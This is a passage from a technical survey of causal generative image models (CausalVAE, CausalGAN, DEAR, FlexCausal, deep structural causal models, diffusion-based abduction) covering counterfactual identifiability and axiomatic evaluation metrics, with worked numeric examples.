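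3. The mask layer recomputes every concept from its direct causes, zᵢ = gᵢ(Aᵢ ∘ z) + εᵢ. Here Aᵢ is the ith column of A and ∘ multiplies entry by entry, so the zeros in Aᵢ remove everything that is not a cause of i. The function gᵢ is mildly nonlinear, which Yang and colleagues found to make training more stable.
4. The decoder draws the image from the result.

Interventions need the mask layer even though the causal layer has already computed z. The user changes a concept's value in z before the mask layer, which then updates that concept's effects. If the user changed z just before the decoder, those effects would not update. The user also fixes the same concept after the mask layer, so that its own equation cannot overwrite the chosen value.

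A model with two concepts shows the difference. Let

z₁ = ε₁ and z₂ = 0.5z₁ + ε₂,

where z₁ might be the pendulum's angle and z₂ the length of its shadow, in arbitrary units. For an image with z = (1, 1.5), the noise is ε₁ = 1 and ε₂ = 1.5 − 0.5·1 = 1. Setting z₁ to 3 and keeping the noise gives z₂ = 0.5·3 + 1 = 2.5, so the decoder draws the new angle with a longer shadow. In an ordinary VAE, changing the first latent variable to 3 leaves the second at 1.5, and the decoder has to combine the new angle with the old shadow. Setting z₂ to 0 in the causal model leaves z₁ at 1, because no arrow runs from the shadow to the pendulum. This is abduction, action and prediction carried out on latent variables.

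Training has to find the encoder, the decoder and the matrix A. Yang and colleagues use the labels u in two places. First, they replace the VAE's usual starting distribution for z with one in which each zᵢ follows a bell curve centred on its own label uᵢ. This ties the variables to their concepts, because a remixed set of variables would be centred on the wrong values. Second, they require A to describe the labels, with the penalty

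l_u = E‖u − σ(Aᵀu)‖²,

where σ is a logistic function that suits binary labels. The penalty is small if each label is predictable from the labels of its causes. A matching penalty, l_m, asks that each zᵢ be close to gᵢ(Aᵢ ∘ z).

Checking every possible graph for loops would take far too long, so CausalVAE uses a smooth formula instead:

H(A) = tr[(I + (c/m)A ∘ A)ⁿ] − n,

where n is the number of concepts and c/m a positive constant. Squaring the entries of A makes them non-negative. Powers of the matrix then add up the strengths of paths through the graph, and the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, counts only paths that end where they began. H is therefore zero exactly when there are no loops. For the two-concept model with c/m = 1, H is 0. If the shadow also affected the pendulum with strength 0.5, H would be 2 × 0.25² = 0.125, and training would push one of the arrows towards zero.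 The complete loss is

L = −ELBO + αH(A) + βl_u + γl_m.

The ELBO is the VAE objective with two divergence terms, one that keeps the noise close to independent normal distributions and one that keeps z close to its label-centred distribution. Because z and A are hard to learn together, Yang and colleagues first fit A to the labels alone for ten passes through the data.

The CausalVAE paper compares its model with ConditionVAE, which uses the labels but has no causal layer, and with a version of CausalVAE without labels or a mask layer. The score below is the maximal information coefficient, in per cent, which measures how strongly the latent variables relate to the labels. The Flow images show a ball raising the water in a cup with a hole in it, and the portraits come from CelebA.

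| Images | CausalVAE | ConditionVAE | CausalVAE without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 95.1 | 93.8 | 21.2 |
| Flow | 72.1 | 75.5 | 22.8 |
| Portraits, smile and related features | 83.7 | 78.8 | 27.2 |
| Portraits, beard and related features | 92.3 | 89.8 | 11.4 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the labels. The graph adds a few points on three of the datasets, but ConditionVAE does better on Flow. On the smile portraits, the standard errors, 6.2 and 10.9, are larger than the difference. The score measures agreement with labels, so a model could score well even if every arrow in its graph were reversed.

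The evidence for the arrows comes from edited pictures, which Yang and colleagues judged by eye. In the Flow images, changing the water level also changed the size of the ball with ConditionVAE but not with CausalVAE. In the portraits, increasing the smile with CausalVAE also opened the mouth, but opening the mouth did not add a smile.

### CausalGAN: a graph over the labels

*CausalGAN* (Kocaoglu, Snyder and colleagues, 2017) had earlier put the causal model in front of the generator instead of inside its latent space. The user supplies images with binary labels and a complete causal graph of the labels. A first GAN learns to produce realistic combinations of labels. Its generator has a small network for each label, connected according to the graph, so the network for "moustache" receives the gender label and its own noise. A second GAN generates a face from the labels and a latent vector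 of independent noise.

Two extra networks help train the second GAN. The Labeler learns to recognise labels in real photographs, and its loss trains the generator to produce images that match the labels it received. The generator can satisfy this loss by producing the same few faces for each label. To discourage this, the Anti-Labeler learns to recognise labels in generated faces, and the generator is trained to make that difficult. The two aims conflict once the images are realistic, so Kocaoglu and colleagues gradually reduce the weight of the Anti-Labeler's loss.

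Suppose half the people in a collection are men, and only men have moustaches. Selecting the faces with moustaches gives only men. Forcing the moustache label to 1 leaves gender unchanged, so half the resulting faces are women with moustaches. Forcing gender to female removes the moustaches, because gender is a cause of moustaches in the graph. A GAN that drew its labels independently would still give some of the women moustaches.

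Kocaoglu and colleagues prove that the best possible generator reproduces the distribution of images for each combination of labels. If the causal graph is correct and there are no hidden common causes, this generator also gives the correct distribution under every intervention. The proof requires every combination of labels to occur in the data, but CelebA has no women labelled as having a moustache. CausalGAN still generated such faces, provided that training was not very long. The result is striking, but CelebA has no photographs with this combination of labels to compare the faces with.

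Like a basic GAN, CausalGAN has no encoder, so it can't start from a given photograph, and its latent vector is just as hard to interpret. Shen and colleagues point out that it feeds the labels directly into the generator and does nothing to align the latent variables with them. The image generator can also reintroduce associations that the graph has removed. When Yang and colleagues forced the beard label in CausalGAN, the apparent gender of the face changed too. The graph doesn't change the gender label in this case, so the change probably came from the second GAN, which was trained on photographs in which beards and male faces occur together.

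### DEAR: partial labels and a partial graph

The method that Shen and colleagues propose, DEAR, needs less information from the user. Like CausalVAE it has an encoder and draws its latent variables from an SCM:

z = f((I − Aᵀ)⁻¹h(ε)).

The functions f and h act on each variable separately. Applying the inverse of f to the variables recovers the linear equations of CausalVAE's causal layer, but the variables themselves can have nonlinear relationships. A discriminator replaces the VAE objective, comparing pairs of real images and their codes with pairs of generated images and the latent variables that produced them. A separate loss on the encoder uses the labels, so only some of the images need them. Shen and colleagues report experiments with as few as 162 labelled portraits and 67 labelled pendulum images, though performance falls with fewer labels. Extra latent variables outside the graph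 represent everything the user has not named, such as the background of a portrait.

A user who doesn't know the exact graph can supply one that contains all the true arrows and perhaps some false ones, or just an order in which causes come before their effects. Shen and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, sufficiently powerful networks and an SCM that can represent the true factors, the best solution is disentangled. They add that this result relies on direct labels of the factors, which is stronger supervision than general theories of identifiability require.

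In the pendulum images, changing the latent variable for the pendulum's angle in a supervised β-VAE also changed the shadow's length. DEAR changed the angle alone when the other variables were fixed, and moved the shadow correctly when they were allowed to change with it. In face images, a user can therefore ask for a smile with the mouth unchanged, or for a smile with its usual effects.

Shen and colleagues also trained classifiers on the latent codes to recognise a combination of facial attributes. With 100 training examples, the better version of DEAR reached 84.4 per cent accuracy, against 77.1 per cent for the best model trained with labels but independent latent variables. When a tenth of the portraits had labels, it reached 80.3 per cent. In another test, an open mouth matched the target label in 80 per cent of the training examples. Accuracy on the worst-affected group was 77 per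 cent with DEAR and at most 65 per cent with the other methods. Separating causally related factors evidently makes codes more useful to a classifier, a benefit Locatello and colleagues had not found in models trained without labels.

### FlexCausal: noise of any shape

Jin, Tao and Zhai (2026), in *FlexCausal*, return to the VAE and drop the assumption that noise follows a bell curve. A bell curve suits a factor with one typical value, but not a filter that is red, blue or yellow. FlexCausal defines each concept's noise as whatever its causes leave unexplained,

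nₖ = zₖ − fₖ(causes of zₖ),

and learns the distribution of nₖ with a normalizing flow, a chain of invertible functions that can bend a bell curve into many other shapes. Each concept also gets a block of several latent variables. For a given image, the encoder allows these to be correlated within a block but not between blocks. The user has to supply labels and the complete graph, and the method assumes that the concepts have no hidden common causes.

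FlexCausal's training includes practice interventions. The program changes one concept, updates its effects, decodes the image and encodes it again. The loss is small if the changed concept and its effects come back with their intended values and all other concepts come back unaltered. This resembles the test that Leeb and colleagues apply to finished autoencoders. Since FlexCausal is trained to pass such a test, passing it afterwards is weak evidence that an intervention worked. To intervene, Jin and colleagues move a block along the line from the average code of images with low label values to the average code of images with high ones, because an arbitrary value might lie far from the codes of real images.

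Jin and colleagues built the Filter dataset, 12,000 computer-drawn images in which a coloured filter casts a shadow. The filter's position clusters around two values and its colour around three. FlexCausal had a maximal information coefficient of 98.9 per cent, compared with 95.6 for CausalVAE. Removing the flow lowered FlexCausal's score to 91.9, while removing the blocks lowered it only to 98.2. The flow clearly matters for these images, but they were designed to have the kind of noise that a bell curve cannot fit.

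The advantage is smaller on faces. FlexCausal scored 60.3 against CausalVAE's 57.7 on portraits with labels related to smiling, and 41.6 against 41.8 on portraits with labels related to age, although Jin and colleagues describe it as the best on every benchmark. Yang and colleagues had reported 83.7 for CausalVAE on smile portraits. The figures are not directly comparable because Jin and colleagues used 30,000 images and slightly different attributes, but a gap of 26 points for the same method suggests that these scores depend heavily on the set-up.

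### Where the arrows come from

CausalGAN and FlexCausal take the graph from the user, DEAR can prune one that has too many arrows, and CausalVAE learns the graph from labels. *Causal Flow-based Variational Auto-Encoder for Disentangled Causal Representation Learning* (2023) places no constraint on the graph. A learned graph may be wrong because, as Kocaoglu and colleagues note, two variables can have the same joint distribution under different graphs. For example, the equations z₁ = ε₁ and z₂ = 0.5z₁ + ε₂, with noise of variance 1, produce the same data as a model in which z₂ has variance 1.25 and z₁ equals 0.4z₂ plus noise of variance 0.8. Setting z₁ to 3 affects z₂ in the first model but not in the second.

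A learning procedure will still choose one direction, but its choice may depend on the units in which the variables are recorded. When CausalVAE first fits A to the labels, it minimises the total squared error of predicting each label from its causes. In this example, the true arrow gives an error of 1 + 1 = 2 and the reversed arrow 1.25 + 0.8 = 2.05, so the procedure chooses the true arrow. Recording z₂ in a unit twice as large halves its values without changing anything about the pendulum or the light. The errors become 1.25 for the true arrow and about 1.11 for the reversed one, so the procedure chooses the wrong direction.

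DEAR removed both unneeded arrows when given only the causal order of the four pendulum properties. But with only an order for six facial attributes in real photographs from CelebA, it learned a strong arrow from "young" to "gender". Shen and colleagues suspect that the two attributes are correlated because of how CelebA was assembled. Hidden common causes can also produce misleading arrows. For example, staying up late might give people both eye bags and a fuller face, and a model without a variable for sleep may learn an arrow between the two.

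Such mistakes are hard to notice. DEAR's classifier reached 82.8 per cent with only the causal order and 83.5 per cent with the full graph, so the false arrow barely lowered its score. Realistic pictures don't rule out wrong arrows either, because Kocaoglu and colleagues point out that a model with wrong arrows can still reproduce every association in the data. The errors appear under intervention. For example, making a face younger in a model with the false arrow could change the person's gender.

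A causal graph can be properly checked only for computer-generated images, because their makers wrote the equations. For portraits, researchers draw the "true" graph from common sense, and it can include debatable claims. In the graph used by Jin and colleagues, for instance, an open mouth causes narrow eyes. A match between such a graph and a model trained on faces shows only that the model is consistent with the researchers' assumptions.

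The graph also describes only the model that contains it. CausalVAE computes the shadow from the pendulum and the light, so the arrows from those two variables to the shadow are true of CausalVAE whether or not they are true of the world. A DCGAN trained on the same pictures has no causal layer and may compute the shadow differently. Fitting a CausalVAE to the DCGAN's images would produce a second generator with its own graph, which would not explain the DCGAN. To find out how the DCGAN makes shadows, an analyst still has to intervene on its hidden channels.

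## Computing how one image would have looked had a factor been different

CausalVAE and related models have to link latent variables to properties of the images. Often those properties have already been measured, and the question is about one image. For example, a doctor who has a patient's brain scan, age and sex may want to know how the scan would have looked had the patient been ten years older. *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker, 2020) proposed the deep structural causal model (deep SCM) for such questions. The user supplies a causal graph that includes the measured attributes and the image, and neural networks learn the equations that relate each variable to its causes.

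### One network for each variable

In a deep SCM, each variable's equation is a conditional generative model. Each noise term affects only its own variable and is independent of the other noise terms, so abduction can recover the noise one variable at a time. Action and prediction then work as in any SCM, and the image network runs last.

Pawlowski and colleagues first tested this on Morpho-MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that they altered so that thicker strokes are brighter. The brightness i depends on the thickness t through

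i := 191·σ(0.5ε + 2t − 5) + 64,

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Take a digit with thickness 2.5 and brightness 183. Solving the equation gives ε ≈ 1, so this digit is brighter than is typical for its thickness. With the thickness set to 3.5 and the same noise, the brightness would have been about 241, whereas a typical digit of that thickness has 232. The image network then redraws the digit with the new thickness and brightness.

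A deep SCM has to learn these equations from examples. Since Pawlowski and colleagues wrote the program that made the images, they could compute the true counterfactuals and measure the error. They compared the full graph with a "conditional" model, which has no arrow from thickness to brightness, and an "independent" model, which has no arrows. The last column gives the average error per pixel after an intervention that adds 2 to the thickness.

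| Model | Log-likelihood (lower bound) | Reconstruction error | Counterfactual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | −5925 | 4.50 | 41.6 |
| Conditional | −5527 | 4.26 | 31.8 |
| Full graph | −5693 | 4.43 | 17.6 |

The conditional model has the best overall fit and the best reconstructions, but its counterfactual error is nearly twice that of the full graph, because it makes the digit thicker without making it brighter. The missing arrow does worsen the fit of brightness alone, which is −4.30 for the full graph and −5.19 for the other two. The image has so many pixels that its contribution to the overall fit far outweighs this difference.

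For brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, nobody can compute the true counterfactual image. Increasing a person's age in the model shrank the brain and slightly enlarged the ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities at its centre, but did not change the pattern of cortical folds. These changes are plausible, but Pawlowski and colleagues stress that any conclusion depends on the assumed SCM being correct. They suggest that scanning the same person again some years later could provide an approximate check.

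Their method also requires that no hidden factor influences several variables, and that every attribute is recorded for every image. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) relaxes the second requirement by using a deep SCM with an extra network that predicts missing attributes from the image, although a wrong prediction carries over into the counterfactual.

### Recovering the noise of an image

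A normalizing flow is invertible, so the program can run it backwards and recover the noise exactly. This works well for single numbers such as brightness but is computationally demanding for images, because every intermediate step must produce as many numbers as the image has pixels. Pawlowski and colleagues therefore used flows for thickness and brightness and a VAE for the image.

The VAE splits the image's noise into a code z, which describes the large-scale structure, and a leftover u for each pixel. The encoder proposes a distribution of codes for the image and the program draws one. The leftover is the difference between the real image and the decoder's reconstruction, divided by the decoder's noise level. If that noise level is constant, as in these experiments, the counterfactual image is

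x′ = x + μ(z; pa′) − μ(z; pa),

where μ is the decoder's output, pa the real attributes and pa′ the new ones. Suppose a pixel has brightness 130, and the decoder gives 120 for the real attributes and 150 for the new ones. The counterfactual pixel is 130 + 150 − 120 = 160. The 10 units that the decoder missed carry over, which makes the counterfactual sharper than the blurry images a simple VAE usually produces.

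Abduction is no longer exact, because the encoder only approximates the distribution of codes that fit the image, and different codes give different counterfactuals. The leftover detail also stays at its original pixel, even if the edge it belongs to should move. When the attributes do not change, the formula returns the original image however poor the code is, so a perfect reconstruction in this case is not evidence that abduction worked.

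With a GAN, training adds an encoder, as in DEAR, and the encoder's output is used as the noise. There is no leftover term, so the counterfactual loses any detail the encoder misses. Pawlowski and colleagues described this option but did not test it. In a later comparison on celebrity portraits, *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that GAN counterfactuals differed from the originals by 0.26 to 0.36 on LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look. The paper attributes most of this difference to poor reconstruction rather than to the interventions.

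### Hierarchical VAEs

The 2020 VAE had limited capacity and worked on low-resolution images. In *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models*, De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues (2023) argue that it succeeded partly because its pixel noise was close to zero. A VAE with so little noise behaves much like a flow, with an encoder that nearly inverts the decoder, but its random samples are poor. They replaced the 2020 model with a hierarchical VAE, which has many layers of latent variables, each depending on the layers above it.

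Modern hierarchical VAEs learn the starting distribution of their latent variables. If this distribution depended on age, the latent variables would no longer be exogenous noise, and it would be wrong to keep them fixed while changing the age. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues offer two solutions. Their "exogenous prior" model keeps the latent variables independent of the attributes, which enter separately at each layer. Their "latent mediator" model lets the attributes influence the latent variables and recovers the noise behind those variables instead,

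U = (z − μ)/σ,

where μ and σ are the encoder's mean and standard deviation. After an intervention, it recomputes the latent variables from the new attributes and the same U. To keep the counterfactual recognisable as the same case, however, they found it helpful to blend the new distribution of latent variables with the one inferred from the original image.

In tests with random interventions on digits, the average brightness error was 9.61 with the 2020 VAE and 2.24 with the exogenous prior model. A classifier recognised the intended digit in 89.5 per cent of the VAE's counterfactuals and 99.2 per cent of the exogenous prior model's. The hierarchical models also produced sharp brain scans and chest X-rays of 192 by 192 pixels.

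Better image quality did not guarantee that a counterfactual image would show the changed attribute. A code inferred from an old person's scan may still contain information about age, and the decoder can then use that information instead of the new age it is given. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues found that this can happen even in a model whose images match the given attributes when generated from random noise. To fix this, they trained networks to predict each attribute from an image, then fine-tuned the image model until these networks detected the requested values in its counterfactuals. A constraint kept the fit to real images from getting worse.

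For brain scans, fine-tuning reduced the error in ventricle volume from about 3.9 to 1.8 millilitres after interventions on that volume. After interventions on sex, the score for detecting the requested sex rose from about 0.82 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. However, the attribute predictors that guided the fine-tuning also measured the improvement, so some of the gain could come from image features that produce the right predictions without being anatomically correct.

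### Diffusion models and semantic abduction

A deterministic version of a diffusion model can also run backwards, from an image to noise. Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, use this backward run as the abduction step. Their "spatial abduction" method runs the model backwards with the real attributes to get a noise map the size of the image, then runs it forwards from that map with the new attributes. The noise map mostly records low-level structure, so a face can gradually change into a different person's face as the model refines the image.

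Semantic abduction adds an encoder that summarises the original image in a code z. The model receives this code at every step, which helps preserve high-level features of the face. The exogenous noise now consists of the noise map and the code.

Like the hierarchical VAE, a diffusion model may ignore the requested attributes. Rasal and colleagues counter this with guidance, which replaces the model's noise estimate at each step with

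e(∅) + ω·[e(c) − e(∅)].

Here e(c) is the estimate given the new attributes and the code, e(∅) is the estimate without them, and ω sets the strength of their effect. The formula gives e(c) when ω = 1, and larger values of ω exaggerate the effect.

When the task was to change one digit into another, DiffSCM, an earlier diffusion method, produced the requested digit in only 17 per cent of cases. Spatial abduction with ω = 1.5 did so in 99.6 per cent. Adding the semantic code lowered this to 97.5 per cent but nearly halved the error in reproducing an image without an intervention. The same trade-off appeared in portraits edited to add or remove eyeglasses. With ω = 2, the semantic code reduced the LPIPS distance from 0.171 to 0.096, while the classifier's score for eyeglasses fell from 99.1 to 96.9. However, in a test with a fuller graph of the digits, the hierarchical VAE reproduced unaltered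 images with less than a hundredth of the error of the guided semantic diffusion model.

Strong guidance makes the intervention more effective but makes the image less like the original. Rasal and colleagues' third technique, dynamic abduction, counteracts the second effect by adjusting the "no attributes" input ∅ at each step, so that the guided path stays close to the path that led from the image to its noise. It preserved backgrounds, hairstyles and skin colour better, although for the examples shown, they tuned the size of the adjustment separately for each image.

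Factors missing from the graph also affected the portraits. Making someone smile sometimes removed their hair or glasses. Rasal and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the model four more attributes, including baldness and hats. They also acknowledge that their model is not identifiable, since several codes may fit the same image equally well and lead to different counterfactuals.

Many users now start from a large pretrained generator instead of training one as part of an SCM. Vishnubhatla and colleagues warn that running such a generator backwards is only inversion, which finds a state z from which the generator reproduces the image, whereas abduction finds the noise in a stated causal model. They are the same if the generator was trained as that model's image equation, but otherwise the recovered state has no causal guarantee.

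They therefore tested a method that skips inversion and changes the original image directly, using the difference between the generator's predictions under the new and old attributes. In brain scans from ADNI, a study of ageing and Alzheimer's disease, they requested larger ventricles. Inversion achieved 82 per cent of the requested change, and the direct method achieved 47 per cent. But inversion produced unstable images in 15 of 273 cases, while the direct method produced none. Neither method can show whether the resulting scan is the one the patient would have had with larger ventricles.

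### Two models with the same data and different answers

The scores so far compare a counterfactual with the request or with the original image. Researchers can compare it with the true counterfactual only for artificial data, such as the digits. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman show why even a perfect fit to real data would not guarantee correct counterfactuals. In their example, T is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and U is uniform between 0 and 1. They define two models, which both set Y = U when T = 1. When T = 0, the "shift" model sets Y = U − 1 and the "mirror" model sets Y = −U.

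In both models, Y is uniform between −1 and 0 when T = 0 and uniform between 0 and 1 when T = 1. No amount of data on T and Y can distinguish the two models, and neither can an experiment that sets T. For a case with T = 0 and Y = −0.2, the counterfactual question is what Y would have been had T been 1.

- In the shift model, −0.2 = U − 1, so U = 0.8 and the answer is 0.8.
- In the mirror model, −0.2 = −U, so U = 0.2 and the answer is 0.2.

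A deep SCM trained on this data could learn either model. The graph is right, there are no hidden common causes, and abduction is exact in both.

Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove that the answer is unique if we also assume that the outcome and its noise are each a single number, and that the equation is smooth and strictly increasing or strictly decreasing in the noise, in the same direction for every value of the causes. This excludes the mirror model, whose outcome increases with U when T = 1 and decreases when T = 0. Under these assumptions, each case keeps its rank when T changes. An outcome of −0.2 is higher than 80 per cent of outcomes with T = 0, so its counterfactual is 0.8, which is higher than 80 per cent of outcomes with T = 1.

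The brightness equation satisfies this condition, since more noise always means a brighter digit. For ventricle volume, the condition would mean that someone whose ventricles are larger than those of 80 per cent of comparable people would keep that rank at any other age. This may be roughly true, but testing it would require more than one scan per person. A similar problem arises with discrete outcomes, such as the next state of an agent's environment.

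An image has many noise variables, and invertibility is then far too weak an assumption to determine the counterfactual. Suppose U consists of two independent numbers drawn from a standard bell curve. Let Y = U when T = 0 and Y = U + (5, 5) when T = 1. A second model is the same except that, when T = 1, it rotates U by 90 degrees before adding (5, 5). Rotation does not change the distribution of U, so both models fit the same data. For a case with T = 0 and Y = (2, 0), the first model gives (7, 5) under T = 1 and the second gives (5, 7). If the two numbers were the width of a person's nose and the size of their ears, the nose would stand out in the older face under the first model, and the ears would stand out under the second.

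The general proof by Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman likewise uses a rotation that applies for some values of the causes but not others. It resembles the theorem of Locatello and colleagues on remixed latent variables, except that the attributes are labelled and the causal graph is known. Even so, labels for age and sex do not determine how the remaining noise carries over from one age to another.

### Assumptions that fix the answer

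Chen and Du (2025), in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, ask how similar two SCMs must be to give the same result for every counterfactual. It is enough that, for each variable, a one-to-one translation turns one model's noise into the other's, with the matching distribution, and produces the same outputs for all values of the variable's causes. They call this exogenous isomorphism. The shift and mirror models are not exogenously isomorphic because their outputs match under the translation U → U when T = 1, but require U → 1 − U when T = 0.

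Chen and Du prove that the observed distribution determines every counterfactual in triangular monotonic SCMs. In these models, the components of each variable have an order. Each component depends on its own noise and the noise of earlier components, and it either always increases or always decreases with its own noise. The analyst must also know an order of the variables in which causes come before effects, and there must be no hidden common causes. The result applies to variables with many components, including images in principle, but the analyst would have to choose an order for the pixels, and different orders can lead to different counterfactuals.

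*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker, 2025) avoids choosing an order by requiring the image equation to be an optimal transport map. Such a map turns the noise distribution into the distribution of images while moving points by the smallest possible average squared distance. Under mild conditions on the distributions, exactly one such map exists. In the example with two noise variables, adding (5, 5) moves each point by a squared distance of 50. Rotating the noise first raises the average to 54, so the requirement rules out the rival model.

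This makes the answer unique within the chosen class of equations, but it can still be wrong about the patient if ageing or disease does not follow an equation of that class. The guarantee also has to be built in during training, so users cannot add it to a finished generator.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues tested the idea on ellipses, for which the correct answer is known. The model sees one point on an ellipse and its angle, but not the ellipse's two axis lengths, and must work out where the point would have been at every other angle. An earlier flow model had an average error of 607 per cent. The optimal transport model reduced this to 0.76 per cent, although a newer flow without optimal transport reached 2.3 per cent when it used 50 computation steps. With two steps, the error was 1.06 per cent with optimal transport and 33.6 per cent without it, so the clearest benefit of optimal transport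 in this test was speed.

Exact optimal transport is hard to compute for large images, so in practice they approximate it on small batches. On chest X-rays, their flow models preserved and changed race much more reliably than the hierarchical VAE. After random interventions, a classifier's score for race differed from its score on real images by 0.7 percentage points for the flow models and 12.5 for the VAE. But the flow models' errors for age were slightly larger than the VAE's. They caution that good scores on composition, effectiveness and reversibility, the usual checks on counterfactual images, do not imply that the counterfactuals are identified.

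When no proof shows that the data determine the counterfactual, an analyst can try to measure how much models disagree about it. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman first train a deep SCM in the usual way. They then train a second one to fit the data equally well while giving counterfactuals as different as possible from the first model's. They use the difference to estimate how wrong the first model could be.

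They tried this on the brightness equation, which is identifiable, and the second model's fit began to worsen as soon as training pushed its answers away from the first model's. In a test with two noise variables and a two-number outcome, the fit stayed good until the squared disagreement was about 1, in units where the interventions themselves change the outcome by about 1. The possible error was as large as the effect being studied. The search can miss a rival model, so a small disagreement suggests but does not prove that the answer is unique. Neither test involved whole images.

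Some researchers accept this uncertainty. *CEPAE* (2026), which computes counterfactuals for time series, concedes that the impossibility result applies to its method and to all other work on multidimensional data. It argues that users often don't need exact identification, and that the tolerable error depends on the application. That is reasonable if someone has measured the error, but this is hard to do for real images because the true counterfactual is seldom available.

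### What to report with a counterfactual image

Before showing a patient a simulated scan of their brain at an older age, the practitioner should write down the causal graph, the reason for each arrow, and the common causes they left out. For example, if the older people in the dataset were mostly scanned at another hospital, the model may change the scan's contrast along with the brain. The practitioner should also report which attributes the program allowed to change with age and which it held fixed, since an image that keeps brain volume fixed leaves out the effect of age on volume.

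The report should next state the assumption that connects this patient's noise to the new image. For a single measurement, the assumption may be that people keep their rank. For the scan, it may be an optimal transport map built in during training. If the practitioner ran a pretrained generator backwards, the report should say that no identification result supports the image. It should also give the guidance strength and any other setting tuned for this scan.

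A single image doesn't show how much the answer could vary. If abduction gives a distribution of codes, the practitioner can draw several and show where the resulting scans differ, as De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) do. These differences reflect only the uncertainty within one model. Repeating the calculation with other plausible graphs, and with a second model trained to give different answers, shows some of the remaining uncertainty. If the ventricles grow in every version but the cortex thins in only some, the explanation should include only the ventricle growth.

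Results for other patients, including failures, should accompany the image. Vishnubhatla and colleagues found that one of their models gave similar faces for many different people, a problem that neither the attribute classifier nor the distance from the original revealed. Where repeat scans exist, the practitioner can compare predicted changes with real ones, though more than age may have changed between the two visits. Pawlowski and colleagues urge caution about using such models for consequential decisions in healthcare. A fair caption for the generated scan would therefore call it a model's estimate under the listed assumptions, not the scan the patient would have had.

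## Checking generated counterfactual images

Researchers seldom have a true image to compare with a generated counterfactual. For example, nobody can scan a patient's brain as it would look today if the patient were ten years older. But researchers can still test whether a model breaks rules that counterfactuals must obey. Galles and Pearl proved in 1998 that three rules, composition, reversibility and effectiveness, hold in every SCM, and Halpern proved that the three are complete, so they fully characterise counterfactuals. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues turned these rules into measurements in *Measuring Axiomatic Soundness of Counterfactual Image Models* (2023).

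### Three axioms as measurements

Monteiro and colleagues treat counterfactual image generation as a single function, f(x, pa, pa′), regardless of the kind of network used. The function takes an image x, its real attributes pa and the new attributes pa′, and returns a counterfactual image.

*Composition* is the rule that setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing. To test it, the program requests a counterfactual with the original attributes and measures the distance d between the result and the original:

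composition = d(x, f(x, pa, pa)).

A perfect model scores 0. Repeating this "null intervention" ten times, each time feeding the output back in, lets small errors build up until they are visible. In their 2025 paper on optimal transport, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues suggest a stricter version in which the result must not depend on the steps taken to reach it. For example, changing age and then sex should give the same image as changing both at once.

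*Reversibility* is tested with a round trip, which changes the attributes and then changes them back:

reversibility = d(x, f(f(x, pa, pa′), pa′, pa)).

In a causal graph without loops, this rule follows from composition, but an approximate model can pass one test and fail the other. The round trip is a fair test only if an image and its attributes determine the noise exactly. Suppose a model removes a man's moustache and then has to restore it. A clean-shaven face doesn't show what shape the moustache was, so the model could restore it exactly only by hiding that information somewhere in the edited image.

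*Effectiveness* is the rule that a variable takes the value an intervention gives it. Checking this requires some way to read attribute k from an image. If rₖ is a classifier or other program that does so, then

effectivenessₖ = dₖ(rₖ(f(x, pa, pa′)), pa′ₖ),

where dₖ is usually accuracy for categories and absolute error for numbers. Monteiro and colleagues change one attribute at a time and apply the readers for all the others too, which reveals whether those stayed as they were.

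To see how the scores behave, they included two models that cannot work. One returns its input unchanged. The other is a VAE without its encoder, which generates a random image with the requested attributes and ignores the original. The test images were handwritten digits in random colours, and the task was to change the digit. Distances are average differences in pixel brightness.

| Model | Composition | Reversibility | Requested digit recognised |
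|---|---|---|---|
| Returns its input | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.5% |
| VAE without encoder | 19.04 | 19.04 | 97.1% |
| Complete VAE | 5.98 | 7.67 | 98.7% |

A model that copies its input scores perfectly on composition and reversibility, and one that ignores its input scores almost perfectly on effectiveness, so detecting either failure requires looking at the scores together. Repeated interventions also reveal how errors accumulate. After ten null interventions, which should leave the image unchanged, the complete VAE's composition error had risen to 17.36, and the image had lost almost everything that distinguished the original digit from a random one.

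Most real models fall between these two extremes, and their designers can choose where. On celebrity portraits, Monteiro and colleagues used a hierarchical VAE with 42 layers of latent variables. When they recovered all 42 from the photograph, the composition error was 3.7 and the F1 score for the requested smile was 0.85. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score, where 1 is best.) When they recovered only eight and drew the rest at random, the F1 score rose to 0.93, but the composition error rose to 20.9. Training affected the same tradeoff. The version with the best statistical fit to the photographs had the lowest composition error, 1.8, but an F1 of only 0.54, because it mostly failed to make the requested change.

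### The 2024 benchmark

Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation*, argue that the axioms are necessary but not enough, since an image can satisfy them and still look wrong. They add two measures. *Realism* is the FID between the counterfactuals and the real images. *Minimality* is the requirement that nothing changes beyond what the intervention calls for, and they estimate it with a score called counterfactual latent divergence:

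CLD = log(w₁·exp(p₁) + w₂·exp(p₂)).

Here p₁ is the share of real images with the new attribute that are at least as close to the original as the counterfactual is, and p₂ is the share of real images with the old attribute that are at least as far from the original as the counterfactual is. The distances come from a separate VAE. With equal weights of ½, a copy of the input has p₁ = 0 and p₂ = 1, which gives a CLD of 0.62. An image further from the original than any real one gets the same score. With p₁ = 0.1 and p₂ = 0.2, the CLD is 0.15. Lower scores are better, and they go to images that have moved away from the old class but no further than necessary.

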